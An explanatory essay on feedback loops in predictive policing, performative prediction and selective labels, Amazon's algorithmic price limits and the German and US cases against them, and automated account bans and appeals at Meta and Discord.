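If the crime rates are equal, they cancel out, and A's expected share of new records equals its share of old ones, so the patrols don't tend towards an even split. If the police start with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B, A will on average get 60 per cent of the patrols for ever, and the records will seem to justify that split.

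Unequal crime rates make the distortion worse. Suppose a visit finds crime 10 per cent of the time in neighbourhood A and 11 per cent in neighbourhood B, and patrols are evenly split at first. B will supply, on average, 52.4 per cent of the first new records, which is also its true share of the crime. But once B gets 52.4 per cent of the patrols, it supplies 54.8 per cent of new records, which brings it still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this continues until B gets all of them. This happens however small the difference in rates, as long as every record comes from a patrol.

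In practice, residents also report crimes, regardless of where police patrol. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries and both match the true crime rates, B gets 53.6 per cent of the patrols under the paper's formula, barely more than it should. The distortion grows with the difference between the neighbourhoods and with the weight given to discoveries. The most dramatic result therefore applies best to offences that residents seldom report, such as drug use. But PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when Ensign and colleagues simulated it with many reported crimes in the data.

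Oakland's figures suggest how much records can differ from behaviour. The data contained 609 past incidents in one area and 7 in another, although estimates based on health surveys put daily drug use only about 56 per cent higher in the first. When the records came only from patrols, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first area, although the correct share was 61 per cent.

The proposed correction discards a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in A and 10 per cent in B, the department drops 90 per cent of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If crime rates are equal and officers discover 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, 9 records remain from each. The department can do this without changing its software, because the correction only filters the data going in. In the simulations,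 patrols then settled around the correct shares. The method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work otherwise.

### What later studies of policing found

The urn model leaves out deterrence, which can reverse the loop. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. After officials changed the software's settings in November 2019, it kept computing the old list of high-risk squares, each 500 feet across, but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare similar squares with and without patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 selected squares. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, and racial disparities in arrests widened. A loop based on burglary might therefore correct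 itself, because patrols reduce the crime that prompted them, while a loop based on offences that officers go looking for could keep growing.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, using real crime records. Feedback loops appeared under both PredPol and ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios, and in five it divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland simulation. The Baltimore simulation keeps the number of crimes the same wherever officers go, so it can't capture the deterrence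 that Jabri measured.

There is still little evidence of a runaway loop in a real police department. The Markup (2021) attributed the shortage of independent studies to companies that had not released their raw data. It also reported PredPol's defence that its software uses no data on race. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial that found no difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial didn't examine the effects of long use, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on feedback loops, notes that their effects may take time to appear.

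Police can also spread patrols out deliberately. In a year-long field experiment, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), officers patrolled no temporary hot spot more than 15 per cent of the time, whereas a programme aimed at chronic hot spots would have sent them to some areas almost every week. The paper advises against using arrest data to choose the areas, because past policing biases it. The lesson still applies to programmes with newer names. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) said that the term "predictive policing" had fallen out of favour, while "data-driven policing" remained popular.

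### Rules that look right because people adapted

A rule can look accurate even in complete records if people have changed their behaviour to comply with it. Suppose 1,000 users of a platform each send more than 20 messages a day to strangers, and 400 of them are spammers while 600 are honest sellers looking for customers. The platform announces that it will ban anyone who exceeds 20 messages a day. In response, 580 sellers cut back, but the other 20 and all the spammers carry on. The platform then bans 420 people, of whom 400, or 95 per cent, are spammers. Without the warning, only 40 per cent of the bans would have been right.

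Each time the engineers retrain the model on new data, they will find that nearly all heavy senders are spammers, so they will keep the rule. The 580 sellers who cut back may have lost business, but they don't appear in any count of wrongful bans because the platform never banned them.

Such a model is performatively stable, which means that it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the condition as

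$$\theta_{PS} \in \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{Risk}\left(\theta, D(\theta_{PS})\right)$$

θ stands for a model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data people generate when that model is in use, and Risk for the average size of the model's errors. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one available, because a different model would produce different data and might make fewer errors on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A rule based on the links in each message might catch just as many spammers and spare the sellers, but the platform wouldn't discover this by retraining.

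Retraining leads to a stable model if people don't react too strongly to each new version. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved this in 2020 for cases where εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε is how much the data change when the model changes, β is how much a change in the data alters the direction of training, and γ is how sharply errors increase as the model moves away from its best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, no more than about 3 per cent of the original distance remains after five rounds.

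That theorem assumes that the operator learns everybody's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining can go wrong when the operator learns the outcomes only of the people it accepts. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender's first model favours one tenth of them and refuses the rest. The favoured tenth repay, the lender retrains on their loans alone, and the new model favours them as strongly as its settings allow. Retraining on complete data would have produced a model that lends to everyone. Retraining goes wrong here even though no applicant changes their behaviour.

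### How an enforcer can find its own mistakes

Combined control makes errors easy to miss, but a random audit can still find many of them. The platform that banned 1,000 people could pick 200 of the bans at random and send them to the independent reviewer. About 20 would be wrong, and the reviewer would recognise about 16, giving an estimated error rate of 8 per cent, give or take 3 or 4 points. Random selection means the estimate also covers people who never appealed. The reviewer still has to be independent, because the platform's own reviewer would repeat most of the original mistakes, finding only 2 of the 20 and putting the rate at 1 per cent.

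Meta, which writes and enforces the rules on Facebook and Instagram, measures its own mistakes in a similar way and publishes the results. People relabel samples of the content it has removed, and a third person settles disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that, by this measure, about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026.

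The same mistakes can look trivial when they are measured against all content rather than against removals. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was an error, and that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. The second figure is small mainly because Meta leaves most posts alone, and it means little to someone whose post was removed. The highlights in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave only the second figure.

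An average can also hide a group that the system treats much worse than others. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures accuracy separately for different types of violation before estimating its total number of wrongful removals, because it removes far more spam than incitement to violence. Accuracy can vary by language too. According to leaked documents cited in York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post for the digital rights group EFF, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 per cent of the time.

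Meta's audit is also not independent, because the people who relabel the samples follow Meta's interpretation of its rules. Better reviewer training alone raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta has begun using AI to measure how common violations are. If Meta measured wrongful removals with models similar to those that made the removals, the audit would again miss the mistakes that both sets of models make.

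Auditors can reread a deleted post, but they can't tell from a file whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often fail when outcomes are missing in this way. Reweighting the records can't supply outcomes that never had a chance to occur. The direct remedy is to delay or withhold some sanctions and see what happens. In the simplest case that *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyses, the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

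Leniency can be harmful. If the platform observed 200 of the 1,000 people it would have banned, it would leave about 180 rule-breakers active to find 20 innocent users. That may be acceptable for spam, but a bank could not do it with suspected thieves. A short delay with a limit on withdrawals would do less damage but also reveal less, because a patient thief can wait.

Some of this information is available without extra effort when several people make the decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that cases often reach one official or another more or less by chance, so someone refused by one official might have been accepted by another. An operator that replaces fifty moderators with a single model loses this source of evidence, because the model refuses the same sort of case every time.

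When outcomes are missing, an operator can still honestly report a range. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can measure exactly how much AI advice improves human decisions, but can give only upper and lower limits for an AI acting alone. With a single group of human decision-makers, the gap between those limits is proportional to the share of cases that the humans refused but the AI would approve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs strong assumptions to narrow a range to a single number. Valdrighi and colleagues account for the range when retraining a model by assuming the worst outcomes for people it rejected. In their lending simulation, this did nearly as well as knowing every outcome.

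The platform would have to vary the message limit to expose the problem with it, because 95 per cent of the bans for breaking it are correct and an audit of them would miss the problem. If the platform told a random tenth of its users that the limit no longer applied to them, about 58 of the sellers who had cut back could start writing to customers again, and the platform could see how much business they had lost because of the limit.

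## Price limits enforced by removing sellers from view: the Amazon cases

Outsiders seldom see how a marketplace enforces its rules. Amazon is the main exception, because competition authorities have spent years investigating its price limits. Germany's authority surveyed online sellers and banned the existing limits in February 2026, and Amazon said it would appeal. The US government has obtained many of Amazon's internal documents, but its allegations have not yet gone to trial.

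### The Buy Box

Several merchants often sell the same product on Amazon and share one page for it. Amazon picks one of their offers for the Buy Box, the part of the page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons, and shoppers who click either button buy from that merchant. The other offers go into a separate list. Offers outside the Buy Box account for less than 3 per cent of purchases, according to the *Complaint* (2023) against Amazon by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law.

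Many offers outside the Buy Box are expensive or slow to arrive, and shoppers would have ignored them anyway, so a seller who loses the Buy Box doesn't always lose 97 per cent of her sales. The loss is still severe, and the FTC quotes Amazon's own staff as recognising that losing the Buy Box makes a seller's sales "tank".

If Amazon disqualifies every offer for a product, it removes the Buy Box from the page. The FTC alleges that Amazon also moves such products down the search results, hides their prices there and excludes them from some advertising and recommendations. More than 70 per cent of shoppers never click past the first page of results, according to court documents described in ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*.

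Amazon can impose this sanction without closing the seller's account or suing. The seller still has a contract with Amazon and may be paying it to store goods that shoppers can't easily find.

### How the price limits work in Germany

According to a June 2025 preliminary assessment by Germany's competition authority (Bundeskartellamt, 2025), Amazon uses algorithms and statistical models to calculate a cap for each seller's price. The models use current and past prices on Amazon and prices at competing shops. Because the caps keep changing, an offer can exceed its cap even though the seller hasn't changed the price.

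Amazon sorts the offending prices into three categories. PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third-party seller prices on marketplace* (2026), a trade news report on the final decision, describes these categories most fully.

| Category | What triggers it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | A statistical model rates the price as a mistake | Amazon removes the offer from the marketplace |
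| Significantly high price | The price is far above what Amazon's models consider appropriate | The offer loses the Buy Box, becomes less visible in search and may lose access to advertising |
| Uncompetitive price | The price compares badly with those of outside shops on Amazon's internal monitoring list | The same as for a significantly high price |

Amazon then asks the seller to move to a reference price that Amazon considers appropriate, and doing so will end the sanction.

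The third category also affects prices outside Amazon. A seller whose product is cheaper elsewhere can comply by cutting her Amazon price or, if she controls the other price, by raising it. A brand with its own website can easily raise its price there. A small reseller can't change what a rival shop charges, so she has to cut her Amazon price or lose the Buy Box. The rule can therefore lower prices on Amazon or raise them elsewhere, depending on who is selling. The German authority was mainly concerned about sellers whom the caps squeezed, while the FTC's case is mainly about sellers who raised their prices elsewhere.

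### The German decision of February 2026

On 5 February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the three mechanisms under Germany's special rules for very large digital companies and under ordinary German and European competition law. Its main reason was that Amazon competes with the merchants whose prices it limits. Amazon's own retail business makes about 40 per cent of the sales on amazon.de, and more than 200,000 other sellers account for the rest. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that influencing competitors' prices was "only permissible in the most exceptional cases".

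The authority also found that sellers could not predict when they would lose visibility, because Amazon did not disclose its models or explain which circumstances would lead to which sanction. Strict caps often left merchants unable to cover their costs, and PPC Land reports that this threatened to drive out mainly small and medium-sized businesses.

Another reason was the effect on shops outside Amazon. Suppose an independent shop cuts the price of a kettle from 40 euros to 36 to win customers. If Amazon's software soon makes its sellers match 36, shoppers have no reason to leave Amazon, and the shop earns 4 euros less on every kettle without gaining customers. The authority concluded that such systematic matching discourages other retailers from cutting prices. Price matching is normally a sign of healthy competition, so this argument depends on Amazon's size and its ability to make thousands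 of independent sellers match at once.

The authority ordered Amazon to give up about 59 million euros as disgorgement, which takes away the profit from an offence without adding a punishment. Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) and Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* incorrectly call it a fine. The order was the first use of powers strengthened by a 2023 reform, which let the authority presume some of the gain instead of proving all of it. The sum is partial because the conduct was still going on, and A&O Shearman's *German competition authority deploys novel profit skimming power for the first time* notes that the authority may increase it.

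The difference affects deterrence because a company that loses only what it gained is no worse off than if it had obeyed the rule, so the deterrence condition isn't met even when detection is certain. The order to stop is therefore more important than the 59 million euros.

Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* puts Amazon's share of German online retail at 70 per cent, but the Bundeskartellamt's own text gives about 60 per cent for amazon.de, including sales by other merchants on the site. The higher number belongs to the market for services that marketplaces sell to merchants, where Amazon takes more than 70 per cent of the revenue. Its share of that market is a better guide to a seller's alternatives, since it shows how little of the business goes to the other marketplaces she could use.

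Amazon may still limit prices in exceptional cases, especially when a price is so excessive that it breaks the law. Jones Day points out that the authority's press release didn't explain when a price becomes excessive, which leaves room for another dispute. For any limits that remain, Amazon's terms must describe in outline how the mechanism works, how often the caps change and exactly what happens to a seller who exceeds one. If a cap is a base value plus a safety margin, the terms must give the size of the margin.

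A seller whom Amazon sanctions must receive a notice that gives the reasons, the product, the time of the sanction, the price that triggered it and the threshold she crossed. These details would help her notice a wrongful sanction. For instance, if the threshold for her pack of three is close to the usual price of one, the software may have compared the wrong products. She could show the notice to an independent reviewer, although it doesn't provide her with one.

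The order gave Amazon three months to propose a solution and nine months to stop. The company announced an appeal almost immediately, according to Chambers' *Dawn of Disgorgement*. Cases under the special rules for digital companies skip the lower courts and go straight to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Amazon could apply for interim relief to suspend its obligations during the appeal. Without a suspension, the nine months would have ended in early November 2026. As of early December, there was no public report of a ruling or of whether Amazon had won a suspension.

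The case shows that an outside authority can overrule Amazon's price limits, but only slowly. The authority opened its investigation in November 2022 and took more than three years to decide.

### From a contract clause to an algorithm

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Their account relies heavily on Amazon's internal documents, but the FTC chose which passages to quote. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

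According to the FTC, Amazon's standard US contract required price parity from at least 2011. A merchant who charged less on her own website or another marketplace was in breach, even if selling there cost her less. Amazon abandoned a similar clause in Europe in 2013, and the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Amazon* recounts that the German authority then dropped its case. In December 2018 Senator Richard Blumenthal asked American competition authorities to look at the US clause, and three months later Amazon quietly stopped applying it to all sellers.

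By then Amazon had another way to enforce the same rule. Since 2015, an algorithm called Select Competitor – Featured Offer Disqualification has removed an offer from the Buy Box if a shop on Amazon's list sells the product for less, even by a penny. The FTC alleges that Amazon greatly lengthened the list after dropping the clause. A senior executive said this would make "the punitive aspect" more effective. In an internal document written weeks after the change, Amazon acknowledged that its expectations of sellers were the same as before. It also recognised that the change could look like "a trick" to win over policymakers.

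The algorithm is in some ways a stronger threat than the contract, because nobody has to notice a breach and decide to act on it. Amazon estimated that it could detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products.

Amazon tells a disqualified seller what the lower price was but, according to the FTC, deliberately doesn't say where it found that price. Because the seller can't tell which shops the rule covers, her safest course is to avoid lower prices everywhere, including at shops it doesn't cover.

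Sellers can also be penalised for prices they didn't set. The FTC says that in 2019 Amazon penalised a brand because another retailer had cut the price of one of the brand's products. The brand promised to "fix the prices at the other Retailers" within days. Another merchant was reluctant to supply any other websites because he couldn't predict what they would charge. Penalising sellers for other retailers' prices gives them a reason to supply fewer retailers, which makes them more dependent on Amazon.

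For many brands, the contract clause effectively remained in force. Since 2018, Amazon's Standards for Brands programme has required them to keep their prices elsewhere at least as high as on Amazon 95 per cent of the time. Amazon can put sellers in the programme against their will and expel them from the marketplace for breaking the programme's terms. Sellers in the programme made 55 per cent of marketplace sales in 2021. A stricter version for some of the largest merchants requires 98 per cent.

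### The alleged loop from fees to weaker rivals

In the FTC's account, the price rule does the most damage when Amazon charges sellers more than other marketplaces do. As a made-up example, suppose an item costs a seller 12 to make and deliver to the marketplace's warehouse, and Amazon takes 40 per cent of the sale price while a rival takes 20 per cent for the same services.

| | Amazon | Rival |
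|---|---|---|
| Fee | 40% | 20% |
| Lowest price that covers her cost of 12 | 20 | 15 |
| What she keeps if she charges 15 | 9 | 12 |
| What she keeps if she charges 20 | 12 | 16 |

Without the rule, the seller could charge 20 on Amazon and perhaps 16 on the rival site, which would give shoppers a reason to try the rival. With the rule, she would lose the Buy Box if she charged 16 on the rival site. She could also charge 16 on Amazon, but she would lose 2.40 on every sale there. She makes more by charging 20 on both sites, so Amazon's fee sets the lowest price on a site that Amazon doesn't own.

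If Amazon raises its fee to 50 per cent, she needs to charge 24 on Amazon and so has to charge 24 on the rival site too. The rival can't win shoppers by cutting its own fee, because she isn't free to pass the saving on to them. It therefore struggles to become a serious alternative, and Amazon can raise its fee again with little risk of losing her.

The FTC alleges that Amazon's share of revenue from merchants who use its warehouses and delivery rose from 27.6 per cent in 2014 to nearly half by the time of the lawsuit. It also alleges that one seller told Amazon it would lose $1.70 per item if it matched a lower outside price, and that another adopted a policy of never selling its products for less at Walmart. According to the FTC, a rival marketplace offered sellers lower fees in return for lower prices, but was told that they couldn't go below Amazon's prices. The marketplace eventually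 wrote software that let sellers match their prices on its site to Amazon's.

To qualify for Prime, Amazon's subscription with fast delivery, merchants in practice have to use Amazon's own warehouses and shipping. This makes it more expensive to sell elsewhere, because an independent warehouse could serve several marketplaces at once. The FTC argues that this requirement and the price limits reinforce each other, because a merchant who can't offer lower prices on a small marketplace has even less reason to pay for separate storage.

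The fees, which total nearly half of sellers' revenue, aren't directly comparable to an ordinary sales commission because they also cover advertising, storage, packing and delivery. Sellers would have to buy some of these services wherever they sold. The FTC says that the share rose for essentially the same services, but Amazon's costs may have risen as well. The comparison with rivals depends on what their fees cover.

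The FTC also quotes a merchant whose profit margin on Amazon had fallen to zero. Even with no profit to lose, some merchants may stay on Amazon and remain vulnerable to threats because their sales still help to pay for staff and stock they have already bought, or because they hope margins will recover. Either explanation would fit the FTC's claim that sellers have nowhere else to go.

The lawsuit separately alleges that Amazon tried to stop other retailers from discounting. GeekWire's *FTC vs. Amazon* quotes the allegation that Amazon responded to their discounts in a way that left them with lower margins and no extra customers. Some pricing programs learn to retaliate like this without instructions, but the FTC alleges that Amazon intended the effect. The FTC also alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products whose prices competitors would raise if Amazon did,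 and that this made Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In The Daily Upside's *FTC Gets Specific in Its Amazon Antitrust Case*, Amazon replies that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" a tool for keeping its price-matching in check.

### Do the limits protect buyers?

Amazon says its pricing rules protect customer trust. A shopper who pays $25 through the Buy Box and then finds the same product elsewhere for $20 may blame Amazon and stop using it. On this view, losing the Buy Box isn't really a punishment, since no shop has to recommend a bad deal. *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (Matussek, 2026) reports that Amazon also argues the German ruling misunderstands how retailers compete and could hinder innovation.

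Economics offers further support, because a marketplace that earns a commission often wants lower prices than its sellers do. Suppose only one merchant sells a certain spare part, which costs her 12, and Amazon takes a 15 per cent commission. At a price of 30 she sells ten a week and makes a profit of 135. At 24 she would sell fourteen and make about 118, so she charges 30. Amazon earns 45 a week when the price is 30 and would earn 50.40 if it were 24. Capping the price at 24 would benefit both shoppers and Amazon, and the merchant would still make a profit.

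Another argument for parity rules is that they prevent free riding. Amazon pays for the search engine, the reviews and much of the advertising that help shoppers find a product. If shoppers then buy it more cheaply on the maker's own website, Amazon earns nothing from the sale. Without parity rules, a marketplace might invest less in helping people find products.

These arguments support some limits better than others. The spare-part example justifies a cap that lets the seller cover her costs, but the German authority found that Amazon's caps often did not. The example also doesn't require comparison with other shops. The free-riding argument works reasonably well for a merchant's own website but poorly for Walmart, which has its own search engine and customers. Neither argument explains why Amazon would withhold the source of a lower price, since a merchant who knew the source could correct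 the problem sooner.

The trust argument would be more convincing if the Buy Box reliably showed the best available offer. In a separate lawsuit, the Arizona Attorney General (2024) alleges that Amazon often gives the Buy Box to its own offers, or to those of merchants who pay for its delivery service, over cheaper offers with the same delivery time. Amazon could also protect trust by telling shoppers that the product costs less elsewhere, whereas removing the Buy Box hides a poor deal without giving them a better one.

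The best-known evidence on whether the limits lower prices comes from Amazon itself. In a 2017 internal memo quoted by the FTC, Amazon staff wrote that disqualification "has not led Sellers to lower their prices". A 2018 analysis reached the same conclusion and noted that it had become harder for sellers to make a profit on Amazon. These findings count against Amazon's defence, which suggests that the rule lowers prices.

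The memo is damaging but not conclusive. It is nine years old, the full text may qualify the quoted sentences, and it doesn't measure what prices would have been without the threat. Some sellers may have kept their prices low from the start to avoid disqualification. The German findings also suggest that the caps force some prices down, since the caps could hardly push merchants below their costs without lowering prices. Shoppers would benefit from the lower prices for a while, though perhaps not after the merchants had left.

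The FTC and the states estimate the overall harm to American consumers at more than 11 billion dollars a year in higher prices. Amazon disputes their case, and the estimate depends on what sellers would have charged if free to discount. The German order could provide better evidence. If Amazon complies, researchers could compare prices on amazon.de and competing sites before and after the change to see whether they move apart. Some prices outside Amazon should fall if the FTC is right, and prices on Amazon should rise if Amazon is right.

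### The American trials

The FTC's case is due to go to trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027 before Judge John Chun, without a jury, according to a 30 November report in *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). Eighteen states and Puerto Rico are suing alongside the agency. On 25 November each side answered the other's last major requests before trial, and replies to those answers are due on 23 December. The judge's rulings on the requests will help determine which claims and expert witnesses he hears.

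California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the state's own case against Amazon in 2022. In April 2026 he said his office had evidence that Amazon got brands such as Levi Strauss and Hanes to press Walmart and Target to raise their prices. He asked for an immediate order to stop the practice. *Judge likely to deny California’s bid to stop Amazon’s alleged price fixing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was sceptical at a hearing in August because the state relied on evidence from 2023. He then refused the order because the state hadn't shown that it was necessary to prevent impending harm (MLex, *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says*). The ruling did not decide whether Amazon broke the law in the past.

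The California trial was due to start in January 2027, but the judge has called that date unrealistic, and no replacement has been announced. In the autumn, Amazon and the FTC argued over whether a delay in California should also push back the federal trial, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. At the end of November, the federal trial was still scheduled for late March.

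Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge in Seattle has also allowed some shoppers to sue as a group, claiming that Amazon's policies towards its suppliers raised the prices shoppers paid on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. If the FTC's trial starts on time, it will begin about twelve years after Amazon started using the algorithm to take the Buy Box away from sellers whose products were cheaper elsewhere.

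## Account bans and appeals handled by the same automated system

Amazon can make a seller hard to find without closing her account, while social media companies can delete a user's account along with its photos, messages and followers. According to European Commission figures in Agence Europe, 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal.

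### One ban from start to finish

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, using Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. The New York Times reported the case in July. Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) retells it, as does a longer article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026).

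| Step | Who or what acted | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Meta marks the accounts for deletion | An older AI tool, according to Meta | Nowhere, as far as anyone outside Meta knows |
| Meta notifies Hanson, naming the policy but no post | Probably software | Hanson could press a button to appeal |
| Meta rejects the appeal a week later | Software, according to press accounts | Meta's staff, if any of them saw the appeal |
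| Meta rules out another review and says it will delete all her data | Probably software | Nobody at Meta whom she could reach |
| Meta restores the accounts and apologises | Meta, after an investigation | A journalist had asked about the case |

The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta replied that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break Meta's child safety rules. Meta therefore considers those bans correct, but it has since restored both accounts.

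One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Shortly before Meta banned her, the group's head, Athenia Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, received a warning about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Sponsors who looked up the group's replacement page saw 500 followers and doubted that the group had existed for 17 years. Blocking a hijacked account makes sense, but keeping it closed after the owner has come forward is a wrongful sanction. Meta's error figures may miss such cases because the content did break the rules.

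Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. Only AI chatbots answered her, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human after* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on CBC reporting, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid $14.99 for a Meta subscription she thought included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Ault suspects someone tried to hack her. Meta has not explained the ban publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it was justified.

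### Meta's plan and its reply to critics

In the month Hanson was banned, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give more enforcement work to advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. The company had used AI to find spam and abuse for years, but the new tools are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. In an early test, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

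In the plan, Meta also promised that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* contrasts this with the experience of users whose appeals failed within days and who could not ask anyone for another review. Months after announcing the plan, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals and better explanations of bans. The group that started the petition also sells account recovery services.

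Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, rejected the claim that AI handles accounts worse than people do. He said the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 per cent more violations. He added that older AI tools had issued all five bans the newspaper raised. He said Meta was committed to making fewer mistakes and helping people protect their accounts, and that "AI is delivering on both".

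These percentages compare the new software with human reviewers, but Roberts did not give the reviewers' own figures. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, software that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes gets 8.7 wrong. If Meta then uses it for twice as many decisions, the total rises from 10 to 17.4. It is also unclear which kinds of violation Meta tested, who judged the answers, and whether a "mistake" includes a harmful post that the software left up. The software could improve on both figures and still be worse than reviewers at account bans, where one error can end a business.

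Neither percentage measures appeals. Roberts's point about older tools is a fair defence of the new ones, but it does not explain why the appeals failed, since appeals exist to correct faulty first decisions. The influencer Roberto Suarez regained his account after the newspaper asked Meta about it, then lost it again over an alleged copyright violation, which he denied. Meta restored it soon after the newspaper asked again.

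Meta has a legitimate reason to be careful about restoring accounts, because a thief with a convincing story could gain control of someone else's. In May, hackers exploited a weakness in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House.

### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board published its first ruling on a permanent account ban on 4 June 2026. Meta referred the case to the Board, which still has no authority to hear users' appeals against account bans.

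The account, which had more than 70,000 Instagram followers, had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the posts were credible threats of violence, but criticized how Meta had reached its decision. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and she had to complain twice before it banned the account. The Board wrote that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

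The Board also found the rules hard to follow. Meta can ban an account for a single "egregious" violation or for an accumulation of strikes, which expire after a year. Meta said on one web page that a 30-day restriction on posting could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. On Instagram, Meta doesn't suspend accounts temporarily. It had restricted this account ten times, but only from broadcasting live, which had little to do with the posts that broke the rules. The next sanction was a permanent ban.

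More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments can't show how often either happens, since satisfied users had little reason to write. But the Board accepted the objection to automated appeals, writing that an appeal is not effective if a company runs the case through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It asked companies to let users explain themselves in writing and to give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation can end an account.

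Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these as guiding principles rather than formal recommendations. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell estimates that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. He credits Meta with doing more than most competitors, partly because its AI assistant can show users why their content was removed and how to appeal.

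### Bad detection and missing review

Two mistakes at other companies help distinguish errors in detection from failures of review. The chat service Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In 2026 its software wrongly matched harmless pictures of grids, including chessboards and screens from the game Minecraft. Discord meant to pause the users' uploads while its staff checked the images, but a bug banned the users instead. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the bug banned about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and 200 more in a single weekend. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public admission to 7 July.

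Discord says that a member of staff reviews every flagged image before the company acts. But according to the company's explanation, quoted by the news site GMX, the bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts". Discord says it has now lifted all the bans, though other users dispute this in a note they attached to its post. Meta has also had a software fault, which it says more than doubled its false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025.

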